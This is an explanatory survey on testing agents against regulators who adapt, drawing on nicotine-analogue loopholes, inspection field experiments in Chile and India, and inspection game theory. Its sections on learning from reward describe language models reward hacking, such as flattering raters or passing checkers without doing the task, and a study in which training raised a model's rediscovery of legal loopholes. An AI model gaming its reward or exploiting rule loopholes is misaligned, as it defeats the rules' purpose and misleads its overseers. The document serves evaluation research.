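# Evaluating agents against adaptive regulators rather than fixed rules

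## Regulators that change their rules: the basic ideas

In this field, a regulator is whoever sets, checks or enforces the rules that others act under. It can be a government authority, a platform's enforcement team, or a program playing that role. Real regulators respond to what they observe by rewriting rules, moving inspectors and raising fines, and the people and firms they oversee respond in turn. Most tests of whether an artificial agent obeys rules leave out this interaction and keep the rules fixed, so the results describe the agent's behaviour under one version of the rules and may be a poor guide to its behaviour under the next.

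### Nicotine in three rounds

The regulation of e-cigarettes in the United States shows the problem on a small scale. In round one, the law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. *Analysis and differentiation of tobacco-derived and synthetic nicotine products* quotes the law's definition of a tobacco product as "any product made or derived from tobacco that is intended ...". Companies needed the agency's authorisation to sell one, and the application was long and expensive. In The Hill's *E-cigarette companies found a loophole in synthetic nicotine*, FDA officials described how the maker of the e-cigarette brand most popular with children took its products off the market after receiving a warning letter.

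In round two, the firm came back with products that it claimed used synthetic nicotine. Puff Bar, a popular brand of disposable e-cigarette, started selling such products in February 2021, according to *An electronic cigarette pod system delivering 6-methyl nicotine, a synthetic nicotine analog* (Jordt, Jabba and colleagues, 2023). Synthetic nicotine is the same molecule as the nicotine in tobacco leaf, but the legal definition depended on where the nicotine came from. Congress amended the definition, and since April 14, 2022 it has also covered products "containing nicotine from any source".

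The third round began in October 2023, when vape shops started selling a product called Spree Bar as exempt from FDA review. Its liquid contains 6-methyl nicotine, which is nicotine with one small group of atoms added. Jordt and colleagues tested three flavours with a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, and found the signal expected for 6-methyl nicotine and none for nicotine. Two years later, the FDA told The Examination that such analogues were not subject to regulation as tobacco products (*What to know about nicotine-free vapes and pouches*, 2025). *Ex-ATF warns of chemical keeping flavored vapes in the hands of children* (Miller, 2026) reports that the chemical was still unregulated in July 2026.

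Someone who evaluated the industry at the end of round one would have found that a warning letter works, because the regulator objected and the firm withdrew. An evaluator who stopped after round two could have replayed the synthetic-nicotine plan against the amended definition, seen it fail every time, and reported that Congress had solved the problem. Both findings would have been accurate about the rules in force, but neither would have helped anyone anticipate Spree Bar.

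This account simplifies the example somewhat. Different firms acted in different rounds, so the industry adapted rather than any single firm. The firms' motives are also disputed. *Toxicity, Chemistry, and Public Health Relevance of Emerging Nicotine Analog Vapes* names six makers, including Outlaw, that introduced analogues to evade FDA review, but the founder of Outlaw Dip told The Examination that customers simply found the chemical smoother. The third-round plan also might not survive a court case. Jordt and colleagues think the exemption claim is wrong, partly because the FDA could treat a product advertised for its nicotine-like effect as a drug.

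Tobacco companies were already studying nicotine analogues in the 1970s, in case governments limited nicotine, but they shelved the work. The plan that appeared in 2023 had therefore been available for decades, and the amendment made it worth using rather than causing someone to invent it. This distinction matters for anyone designing a test.

### The vocabulary

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions and whose results someone can score, such as a person, a firm, a simulated trader or a language model. An *evaluation* puts an agent in a defined situation and scores what it does. In a *fixed-rule test*, the rules, checks and penalties stay the same whatever the agent does. In an *adaptive-regulator test*, at least one of them changes in response to what the agent has done.

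A *loophole* is a gap that lets an agent satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. An *exploit* is a particular plan that uses a loophole or evades a check. One loophole can support many exploits. In 2021 the loophole was a definition that depended on where nicotine came from, and the exploit was to buy nicotine from a laboratory. A *patch* is a change to a rule or check meant to stop an exploit already seen. Some patches cover more than others. Congress named one molecule, so its patch did not cover chemically related ones. California's January 2025 restrictions on flavoured products extend to "nicotinic alkaloids and nicotine analogs", so a manufacturer would have to change its product much more to get around them.

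*Displacement* means that a violation moves to another time, place or method instead of stopping. In January 2020 the FDA acted against flavoured e-cigarette cartridges but left disposable devices alone. *An Assessment of Vape Shop Products in California* reports that monthly sales of fruit- and candy-flavoured disposables grew by 290% between February 2020 and November 2021, to 6.46 million devices. An evaluator who counted only cartridges would have missed this growth. Sales figures alone don't distinguish buyers who had switched from cartridges from those who were new, and researchers face the same difficulty in almost every attempt to measure displacement.

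### Text, checks and penalties

A regulator can change the text of a rule, how it checks for violations, or the penalty. Suppose a firm gains *g* by breaking a rule, inspectors catch it with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*. If the firm cares only about money, breaking the rule pays whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *F*. Better checking raises *p*, and a harsher penalty raises *F*. Changing the text instead alters which actions count as violations.

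The wrong kind of change can achieve nothing. If synthetic nicotine did fall outside the old definition, doubling the inspections in 2021 would only have doubled the visits to firms that were within the law. New wording is equally useless against concealment. The Examination cites a study of eight products that listed nicotinamide, a vitamin, as an ingredient. Six of them also contained 6-methyl nicotine, which was not on the label. However well a regulator drafts its definitions, it will miss this if it relies on labels instead of laboratory tests. An evaluation therefore needs to report what kind of change the regulator made, not only that it adapted.

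### Best responses and commitment

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, is the standard way to describe the two sides. In an invented example, a factory chooses each day whether to comply or dump waste. Complying earns it nothing extra. Dumping earns it 100 if no inspector comes and costs it 300 if one does. An inspection costs the regulator 20 and prevents any harm that day, while uninspected dumping costs the regulator 200.

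A *best response* is the action that serves a player best given what the other player does. If the regulator never inspects, the factory's best response is to dump. If the factory always dumps, the regulator's best response is to inspect daily. The factory's best response to daily inspection is to comply, but if the factory always complies, the regulator does better to stop inspecting and save its 20. The cycle then repeats, so no pair of predictable choices is stable.

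A *mixed strategy*, a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, can settle it. If the regulator inspects on a quarter of days, chosen at random, dumping earns the factory 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 300 = 0 on average, the same as compliance. If the factory dumps on a tenth of days, skipping an inspection costs the regulator 0.1 × 200 = 20 on average, the same as inspecting. These two plans form an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. The equilibrium costs the regulator an average of 20 a day.

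The regulator can do better by going first. In a *Stackelberg game* a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. If the regulator publicly binds itself to inspect on slightly more than a quarter of days, dumping loses the factory money on average. The factory then complies every day, and the regulator pays only for its inspections, a little over 5 a day. The commitment has to be real because the regulator is tempted to stop inspecting once the factory complies, and a factory that learns this will start dumping again. People do learn enforcement patterns in field experiments, so this is also a practical problem.

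A fixed-rule test measures how an agent responds to one regulator's strategy. If the agent has had time to learn, the test may come close to measuring its best response to that strategy. It can't show how the agent would respond to a different strategy.

### Learning from reward

Many artificial agents find their responses by *reinforcement learning*. The program tries actions and receives a number (the reward) for each result. A training procedure then makes actions with higher rewards more likely, so nobody needs to tell the program how to score well. With a language model, the trainer typically samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and shifts the model towards those that scored above the group's average.

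*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A model trained on human ratings may learn to flatter the raters, and one trained to pass an automatic checker may learn to pass without doing the task. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, point out that regulations resemble reward functions because both set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and both only partly state their purpose. On this view, a loophole in a law is much like a flaw in a reward function. They differ in that a court can look past a statute's wording to its purpose, while a reward function scores only what it measures.

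### Goodhart, Lucas and the Red Queen

The worry that a statistical relationship may break down once it is used for control is older than machine learning. In Goodhart (1997), *Whither Now?*, Charles Goodhart recalls his work as an economist at the Bank of England. Around 1970, he and his colleagues estimated how much money people in Britain wanted to hold at given incomes and interest rates, and found the relationship quite stable. The Bank used this to argue for scrapping its direct limits on lending, since interest rates alone could keep a stable demand for money in check. The new system arrived in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Banks competed so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again.

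Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for whichever measure of money the central bank had picked as its guide. In 1975 he wrote a joking footnote, now known as *Goodhart's law*, which says that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. The shorter version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later. Critics blamed the British episode on lax monetary policy instead, so the law's founding case is disputed.

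Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguished at least four kinds of failure that the law covers, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. Picking basketball players by height alone disappoints even if nobody cheats, because height is an imperfect sign of skill. In the *adversarial* kind, someone games the measure on purpose. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant divide this kind further by how the regulator and the agent behave. A better measure helps both a basketball coach and a regulator, but if the regulator has opponents, they will try to game the new measure too.

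Goodhart himself refers readers to the *Lucas critique* for the serious side of his joke. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), was attacking the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. In simplified form such a model is

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *e*ₜ)

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* the policy and other outside influences, *e* random shocks, and *θ* a set of numbers that describe how people behave. Economists estimated *θ* from past data, put in a different policy, and read off the result. Lucas objected that *θ* sums up decisions people made under the old policy, and people will decide differently under a new one. He therefore wrote it as *θ*(*λ*), where *λ* describes the policy rule.

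Lucas gives the example of a temporary income-tax surcharge. People set their spending largely by the income they expect over the long run, so a short-lived tax hardly changes how much they spend. Because their after-tax income falls, they spend a larger share of it. A model that holds this share at its past value will predict too large a drop in spending. The model may have forecast well until then, but Lucas insisted that its good record was no evidence that it could compare policies. Similarly, an agent's clean record under a fixed rule is no evidence of how it will behave when the regulator changes the rule.

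Lucas argued that economists can still hope to estimate how behaviour varies with a policy rule if the rule is stable and people understand it, but not if policy is a series of unannounced, arbitrary decisions. This suggests that the regulator in an adaptive-regulator test should change its rules by a stated procedure rather than at the tester's whim, so that a second tester can repeat the test.

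The idea of two sides endlessly adapting to each other comes from biology. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, within a given group of organisms, a species' chance of extinction did not seem to depend on how long it had existed. *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) describes the pattern as exponential decay, *N*(*t*) = *N*₀*e*^(−*δt*), with a constant extinction rate *δ*. This is odd because, if evolution makes species better adapted, older lineages should be safer. Van Valen proposed that much of any species' environment consists of other species, which are also evolving. He named this the *Red Queen hypothesis* after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

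Biologists have questioned how constant extinction rates are, and some think climate and geology matter more over long periods. There is better evidence for continual mutual adaptation over short periods, for instance between water fleas and a bacterium that infects them. Writers on regulation borrow the phrase *Red Queen dynamics* for continual adaptation by two opponents in which neither gains a lasting advantage. Whether this analogy fits a given case has to be checked against evidence, because some patches do end the problem and some regulators lose.

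### Adapting in context and adapting by training

"The agent adapted" can mean that the agent responded to new information during a task or that further training changed it. An *episode* is one run of a task from start to finish. During an episode, a language model works from its *context*, the text currently in front of it, while its *parameters*, the numbers set by training, stay the same. If a notice of a new patch appears in the context, the model can read it and choose another plan, but this adaptation is lost when the context is cleared. Further training changes the parameters, so whatever the model has learned carries over to later episodes, including ones that never mention the patch.

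A model can find many more loopholes when training also updates its parameters than when it only reads a list of past patches. Liu and colleagues gave a model a growing list of patches on simulated versions of real regulations. It rediscovered 42.81% of the known loopholes when it could only read the list, and 61.25% when reinforcement learning also updated its parameters. This result comes from one model and one training recipe, and a more capable model might make much better use of its context.

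Testing in context shows how a finished model might respond to a regulator that changes its rules. Testing through training shows what a developer might produce by rewarding a model for results while a regulator keeps patching its rules. This training can produce a harmful model even if the original was harmless. Some systems fall between these two cases. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next never changes its parameters, but it can remember which inspections happened and which did not. A tester who wipes the notes between episodes will therefore measure an agent that remembers less than the one people use.

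## How people learn an enforcement pattern: field experiments

People who face inspections rarely know the regulator's plan, so they infer it from the inspections they see and from what others tell them. Economists can study this learning by persuading a government to choose at random which places inspectors visit on a fixed timetable and which they visit on changing days. If the places were alike beforehand, later differences in behaviour probably come from the timetable. Two unusually detailed experiments did this, one with fish vendors in Chile and the other with drunk drivers in India.

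### The hake ban in Chile

Chile bans catching or selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes what happened in 2015, when the national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, agreed to enforce the ban on schedules drawn up by the researchers.

Most hake reaches consumers through outdoor markets. Vendors rotate between markets in groups called circuits. A group might sell in one place on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The experiment covered 106 circuits in Chile's five central regions, excluding the city of Santiago. The researchers assigned 83 circuits to inspections and 23 to none. On each visit, two officials were to check every fish stall in a market. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and owed a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

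Inspectors were to visit 39 of the 83 circuits on a predictable schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9am, and the other 44 on days that changed from week to week. Independently of this, 49 circuits were due one visit a week and 34 were due two.

To find out what vendors did when no inspector was around, the researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers to pass as ordinary customers. The shoppers made about 900 stall visits in September and asked for hake even when none was on display. Some vendors hid hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed that it had been frozen since August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine a vendor who told this story. Many of these vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh.

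Before the inspections started, about 43% of vendors in the control markets were selling hake. Sales then fell everywhere, so the estimates compare the fall in inspected circuits with the fall elsewhere. Inspections alone made vendors 17.8 percentage points less likely to have fresh hake on display. Once hidden and "frozen" hake count as well, the effect shrinks to 13.0 points, with a standard error of 8.9, which is too imprecise to rule out no effect at all. The schedule made a large difference to this broader measure:

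| Inspection schedule | Change in the chance that a stall sold any hake | Standard error | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | −19.2 points | 9.4 | $4.51 |
| Predictable | −6.0 points | 8.3 | $13.11 |
| One visit a week | −16.2 points | 9.0 | $4.13 |
| Two visits a week | −7.0 points | 9.5 | $17.79 |

The advantage of unpredictable visits is statistically significant (*p* = 0.036). The more surprising result, that frequent visits did worse, is much less certain, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 28% of the time if frequency made no difference. Inspectors also made fewer visits than planned. According to their logs, they never visited 31% of the circuits that were due inspections, and they made an average of 2.5 visits over the month.

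The timing of the tricks suggests that vendors were learning. Hiding and freezing were unusual at the start of the month. By the end, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected circuits did one or the other, and after a fourth visit almost all did. These percentages are based on small numbers, because few stalls still sold hake by then. In control markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected market, the shoppers found no hiding or freezing. In closer control markets, 4% of vendors hid or froze their fish, so news of the inspections had probably spread.

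Vendors also moved their illegal sales to the weekdays and markets that inspectors had not visited. This evidence is weaker because Sernapesca chose which market in a circuit to visit partly for its own convenience. The researchers registered their main comparisons in advance, but not their tests of how vendors learned.

### What a vendor learns from an inspection

An inspection can discourage a vendor from selling by suggesting that inspections are common. But it also shows her how inspectors search, which makes them easier to fool. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak built a model to work out which effect is stronger.

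The vendor starts with a belief about the daily chance of an inspection, in the form of a *Beta distribution*. This is a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, and it works like a tally of imaginary past days, *α*₀ with an inspection and *α*₁ without. After *t* − 1 real days and *Y* real inspections, her estimate of the chance is

*p* = (*α*₀ + *Y*) / (*α*₀ + *α*₁ + *t* − 1)

If *α*₀ is 2 and *α*₁ is 38, her estimate starts at 5%. Three inspections in the next ten days raise it to 5/50, or 10%.

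Let *v* be her gain from selling, *Ω* the fine and *c* the cost of concealing the fish. Let *g*(*Y*) be the chance that concealment saves her from a fine after she has seen *Y* inspections. Her expected payoffs are then:

- sell openly: *v* − *Ωp*
- sell concealed fish: *v* − *Ωp*(1 − *g*(*Y*)) − *c*
- sell no hake: 0

Concealment is better than selling openly if *p* is above *c*/(*Ωg*), because the fines it avoids then outweigh its cost. It is better than not selling if *p* is below (*v* − *c*)/(*Ω*(1 − *g*)). Both conditions can hold only if *g*(*Y*) is greater than *c*/*v*. Until her skill passes that ratio, concealment is not her best choice, whatever she believes about inspections.

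The paper's simulations use *c* = 0.1, *Ω* = 18 and *g*(*Y*) = 0.7/(1 + exp(12 − 2*Y*)), with gains from selling of 0.5 to 1.5. For a vendor in the middle of that range, *v* = 1, so *g* must exceed 0.1. It is only 0.08 after five visits but rises to 0.35 after the sixth. Before the sixth visit, she stops selling hake once she thinks the chance of an inspection is above 1/18, or 5.6%. After six visits she will sell concealed hake at an estimated risk of up to 7.7%, and after eight visits at up to 16%. Her estimate of the risk also keeps rising, so she may still decide not to sell.

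Inspectors who come in half of all periods make their sixth visit around period 12, compared with around period 20 if they come in 30% of periods. In the simulations, frequent inspection cuts sales faster at first, does worse than infrequent inspection between about periods 12 and 24, and then does better again. Concealment never works more than 70% of the time, so once vendors have little left to learn about evasion, the higher inspection rate deters more of them.

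The researchers picked these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from the Chilean data. Real vendors took up concealment well before a sixth visit. The ban lasts only a month, so the experiment could not show whether frequent inspections would have worked in the long run.

### Checkpoints in Rajasthan

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, studied a crackdown on drunk driving in Rajasthan, India. Drivers there had almost no experience of such enforcement. Surveyors spent 925 nights watching roads in the control areas and saw a police checkpoint on seven of those nights.

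Each local police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, while others rotated among all three on random days. The researchers also varied the number of checkpoints from one to three a week and the length of the campaign from one to three months. In two rounds, in 2010 and 2011, they assigned 147 stations to run checkpoints and 76 to carry on as before.

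Across all stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% relative to control stations during the campaign and the 90 days after it. The paper's abstract attributes these reductions to rotating checkpoints, but its results section reports them as the average for fixed and rotating checkpoints together. Rotating checkpoints alone cut night accidents by 35% and night deaths by 36%, although the estimate for deaths is uncertain (*p* = 0.08). *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped fund the trial, gives these effects as 29% and 30%. Fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect on either outcome. Rotating checkpoints clearly reduced accidents more than fixed ones did, but the difference in deaths could easily be due to chance.

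The arrests help explain why. At stations with fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they checked. Drivers had probably learned which road to avoid, because if they had stopped driving drunk, accidents should have fallen too. Where checkpoints rotated, no alternative route was reliably free of them, and the number caught per night held steady. Some drivers there may have shifted to driving during the day instead, since daytime accidents rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant.

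### Learning only about the road taken

In the Chilean model, the vendor learns from an inspection even on days when she isn't selling hake, but a driver who stays at home learns nothing about where the police are. Banerjee and colleagues therefore describe drivers' choices as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option only by trying it. Trying an option that looks slightly worse can be worthwhile because the information helps with later choices.

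Each night, a driver in the model drives drunk on one of three roads or stays at home. The immediate payoff from road *r* is *d*ᵣ − *πλ*ᵣ*c*, where *d*ᵣ is the benefit of the trip and *c* the cost of meeting a checkpoint. The driver believes with probability *π* that the crackdown is still on, and *λ*ᵣ is the estimated chance of a checkpoint on that road if it is. Beliefs about *λ*ᵣ follow a Beta distribution, as the vendor's did. After a trip without police, the driver revises *π* to

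*π*′ = (1 − *η*) × *π*(1 − *λ*ᵣ) / [*π*(1 − *λ*ᵣ) + (1 − *π*)]

where *η* is the nightly chance that the police end the crackdown. The fraction reflects the fact that a quiet road could mean either that the crackdown is over or that the police were elsewhere.

The researchers estimated these beliefs from accidents and arrests. Drivers seem to have started with *η* at about 21%, so they would expect half of all crackdowns to end within three nights. A driver who meets a checkpoint tonight therefore gives the crackdown a 79% chance of continuing tomorrow. If that driver takes the second-ranked road tomorrow, where *λ* starts at 11.9%, and sees no police, the estimate for the following night drops to about 61%. It would be 63% if the driver stayed home, so most of the drop comes from the belief that crackdowns are short.

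The model also explains how fixed checkpoints could deter drunk driving on a road the station had never checked. Just after the campaign, police were to hold one last check on the second-ranked road in every area. Stations that had rotated their checkpoints caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than control stations did, and stations with fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer. According to the estimates, drivers already had fairly firm expectations of police on the second road, so a checkpoint on the first was enough to keep them away from both. They expected few police on the third road and held that belief so weakly that one trip without seeing police could reassure them. In the simulations, drunk driving soon rises again on the third road when the police check only the first.

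This explanation is plausible but not well tested. Only about 60% of stations carried out the last check, and the estimated cost of meeting a checkpoint has a standard error almost as large as the estimate. The researchers also had no second campaign to test the model's predictions on.

Drivers also learned that enforcement had stopped. J-PAL reports that the effect wore off over about 91 days, and that drivers went back to their old habits sooner where checks had been frequent. They may have reasoned that the police could not run another intense campaign so soon.

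### Published schedules and unchecked accounts

Some regulators publish their monitoring schedule, so people don't have to learn it from experience. Each year the US Environmental Protection Agency lists the dates, six days apart, on which local agencies must report levels of fine particles in the air, according to Law in Action's *When the Cat’s Away the Mice Pollute*. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air around these monitors was significantly worse on other days than on reporting days. An Economist article reposted as Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* puts the average difference at 1.6%.

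That gap is small, but it is hard to explain without the monitoring schedule, because weather and natural dust do not follow a six-day calendar. Zou traces it to short drops in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. The American Economic Association notes that the counties with the largest gaps tend to have a lot of mining and wood-product manufacturing.

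People can also learn which facts a regulator can check. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite work by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal on Ecuador, where the tax authority obtained better information about firms' revenues. Firms corrected their reported revenue but raised their reported costs to match, so their tax bills stayed about the same. Suppose a firm reports revenue of 100 and costs of 80, and pays tax on a profit of 20. If the authority then shows that revenue was really 150, the firm can report costs of 130 and still pay tax on a profit of 20. The new information made reported revenue more accurate, but the misreporting moved to another line of the tax return.

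Sometimes the regulator's own staff are the ones who adapt. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also mention a scheme in India that monitored nurses and punished them for absence. It worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it had no effect.

### Measuring behaviour in secret

Sernapesca's inspectors found illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the share the mystery shoppers found. An evaluation based on the inspectors' logs would have counted much of the concealment as compliance. An outcome measure that the regulated people don't know about avoids this problem. Zou's satellite readings served the same purpose, and testers of AI agents need a similar measure.

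The shoppers did not know which circuits were due inspections, so their expectations could not bias what they recorded. To protect the vendors, the researchers also refused to tell Sernapesca which vendors or markets had sold hake. This helped keep the measure secret too. If fines had followed the shoppers' visits, vendors would have had a reason to distrust unfamiliar customers and to evade the shoppers as well as the inspectors.

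The shoppers could also report things they had not been asked about. The researchers had not anticipated the freezing trick and began to record it systematically only after shoppers noticed it. With a closed checklist, the researchers might have missed the more common of the two tricks.

The shoppers could not ask vendors how much hake they had sold without arousing suspicion, so the data show only whether a stall had any. They also could not safely watch for bribes or threats between vendors and inspectors. Vendors who closed their stalls dropped out of the data, and correcting for this raises the estimated effect of inspections from 13.0 to 14.1 points.

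Covert measurement can also change the behaviour it is meant to record. In an earlier trial with the Rajasthan police, Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India*, sent decoys to police stations to see how officers treated the public, and the visits themselves changed how the police performed.

### When fixed or targeted enforcement does well

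These findings don't imply that a regulator should always spread its inspections at random. In a policing experiment in Jersey City that Banerjee and colleagues cite, officers concentrated on places known for drug dealing. Crime in the surrounding areas fell relative to areas further away, whereas displacement would have raised it.

The Chilean model gives one reason concentrating inspections can be better than spreading them evenly. Once the vendor whose gain from selling is 1 has learned all she can about evasion, she sells concealed hake whenever the chance of an inspection is below 16.7%. Suppose she works in two markets, and the chances of inspection in each can add up to only 25%. If they are split evenly, each market gets 12.5%, and she sells in both. If the inspectors put the full 25% into one market, she stops selling there. An agency with few inspectors may therefore do better by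 concentrating them in one place, even though everyone can see which place it is.

The best enforcement plan also depends on what people already believe. Banerjee and colleagues used their estimates to simulate different ways for police to use 20 checkpoints. For drivers with the beliefs found in Rajasthan, the best plan spread the checkpoints over 100 days, put 40% of them on the top-ranked road, and cut drunk driving by 67%. For drivers who already knew police practice well, the best plan lasted only 20 days, put 90% of the checkpoints on that road, and cut drunk driving by 97%. Such drivers take the first checkpoint as a sign that a serious campaign has begun. The other 10% went to the remaining roads, because drivers would switch to those roads if they knew that police never went there. Both reductions are simulated, and nobody has tried the second plan on real drivers.

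Random selection also makes no use of what inspectors know. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *The Value of Discretion in the Enforcement of Regulation* (2018), studied environmental inspections of industrial plants in India. They estimated that the inspections a regulator aimed at suspected heavy polluters reduced pollution more than the same number of randomly assigned inspections would have. This is compatible with the results from Chile, because an inspector can use experience to decide which plants to visit and still keep the date secret.

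A regulator can also reduce the gain from breaking the rule instead of inspecting. In some of the Chilean circuits, Sernapesca sent letters, flyers and posters asking local consumers to respect the hake ban. The chance that a stall sold any hake fell by 13.1 percentage points, almost the same as with inspections alone. The campaign cost $4.98 per fish saved. The shoppers found no hiding or freezing in circuits with only the campaign, since neither helps a vendor whose customers no longer want the fish. Unpredictable inspections cost slightly less per fish saved, but the government expected vendors to keep finding ways around them, so in 2016 it expanded the information campaign instead.

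## Randomised inspections and patrols

The trials in Chile and Rajasthan compared a few enforcement schedules that researchers had picked in advance. Researchers can instead use game theory to calculate a schedule from what each side stands to gain and lose. The same theory makes an odd prediction about fines, which economists and sociologists have tested in the laboratory. American security agencies have also used game theory since 2007 to schedule police checkpoints, air marshals and boat patrols.

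### The inspection game

The factory and the regulator described earlier were playing what game theorists call the *inspection game*. Its general form needs four numbers. An undetected violation gains the agent *b*, and a detected one costs it *f*. An inspection costs the regulator *c*. An undetected violation costs the regulator *d*, while detection averts the harm. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the table gives the agent's payoff first:

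| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | −*f*, −*c* | *b*, −*d* |
| Agent complies | 0, −*c* | 0, 0 |

If the regulator inspects with probability *q*, a violation earns the agent (1 − *q*)*b* − *qf* on average. This equals zero, the payoff from complying, when *q* = *b*/(*b* + *f*). If the agent violates with probability *v*, an inspection costs the regulator *c*, while skipping it allows an average harm of *vd*. These are equal when *v* = *c*/*d*. The two rates form the equilibrium if an inspection costs less than the harm it could prevent.

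Take *b* = 10, *f* = 40, *c* = 2 and *d* = 20. The regulator inspects on 10/50, or 20%, of days, and the agent violates on 2/20, or 10%. The regulator's average cost is 2 a day. Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, with strange results when a payoff changes:

| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Regulator's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Fine doubled to 80 | 11% | 10% | 2 |
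| Agent's gain halved to 5 | 11% | 10% | 2 |
| Inspection cost halved to 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 |
| Harm doubled to 40 | 20% | 5% | 2 |

Doubling the fine cuts inspections almost in half and leaves violations at 10%. If the agent violated any less often, the regulator would stop inspecting and the agent would again gain from violating. The people who suffer the harm end up slightly worse off because, with fewer inspections to avert violations, undetected ones rise from 8% to 8.9% of days. This extra harm exactly cancels what the regulator saves on inspections.

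### Tsebelis's argument about penalties

The political scientist George Tsebelis turned this result into a general claim about crime. The standard economic model, which Gary Becker published in 1968, treats the chance of detection as fixed, so a higher penalty reduces crime. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, objected that the police also respond to what offenders do. He concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, a harsher penalty leaves crime unchanged in equilibrium and reduces enforcement. A government that wants less crime should therefore change the incentives of the police. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a responsive opponent as a fixed probability, as a driver does who thinks of the chance of being caught speeding like the chance of rain.

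Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, replied that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. Even when both sides move at once, they argued, it holds only if the policy-maker has a few separate options and the payoffs change only slightly. In the example above, a payment of more than 10 for complying would make compliance the agent's best response even without inspections, and the equilibrium with random violations would disappear. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game's payoffs from empirical studies of crime and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

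The equilibrium violation rate also depends on who receives the fine. If the regulator keeps it, each violator it catches is worth *f* on top of the averted harm, and the rate becomes *c*/(*d* + *f*). In this case a higher fine does deter violations, and raising it from 40 to 80 lowers the rate from 3.3% to 2%.

People who learn by trial and error may also never reach the equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who sometimes copy a peer with a higher payoff. In very large populations, crime grows while inspections are rare and shrinks once they are common, so both rates circle the equilibrium without settling there. In smaller populations, chance eventually leads everyone to make the same choice. Crime is then more likely to die out when penalties are either high or barely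 larger than the gain from crime than when they are in between. When there are extremely few inspectors, the size of the penalty makes no difference.

These simulated citizens can only copy one another, so crime cannot return once the last criminal reforms. The model is therefore a poor guide for any regulator whose opponents think up new plans. It does show that Tsebelis's conclusion depends on the players reaching the equilibrium and staying there.

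### What people do in the laboratory

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people in Leipzig played a version of the game for money. Participants first earned points in a quiz. In each round, two of them could steal from each other, and each had an inspector. Stealing gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points, and catching a thief earned 10. The fine for a caught thief was 6 points in one half of the rounds and 25 in the other, and half the participants faced the higher fine first.

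| Fine | Predicted theft | Observed theft | Predicted inspection | Observed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 50% | 54–72% | 83% | 48–64% |
| 25 points | 50% | 33–52% | 20% | 31–56% |

The observed figures cover the middle half of rounds in both orders. The higher fine reduced inspections, as Tsebelis predicted, but by much less than the theory implies. It also reduced theft, contrary to the theory.

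To explain this, Rauhut and Junker simulated players whose decisions were partly calculated and partly random, and a roughly even mix came close to the human results. They concluded that punishment works because people are imperfect strategists, since perfectly rational inspectors would inspect less until the higher fine had no effect. But the simulation does not establish that people were choosing at random. Participants had only 15 rounds at each fine and saw only the decisions of the people they met, so they may instead have been slow to learn.

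*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studied an inspection game and found that fines deterred non-compliance, as standard theory predicts for that game. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) gives a different reason why high fines might fail, which is that enforcers may be less willing to impose a large fine when it is unclear whether someone broke the law.

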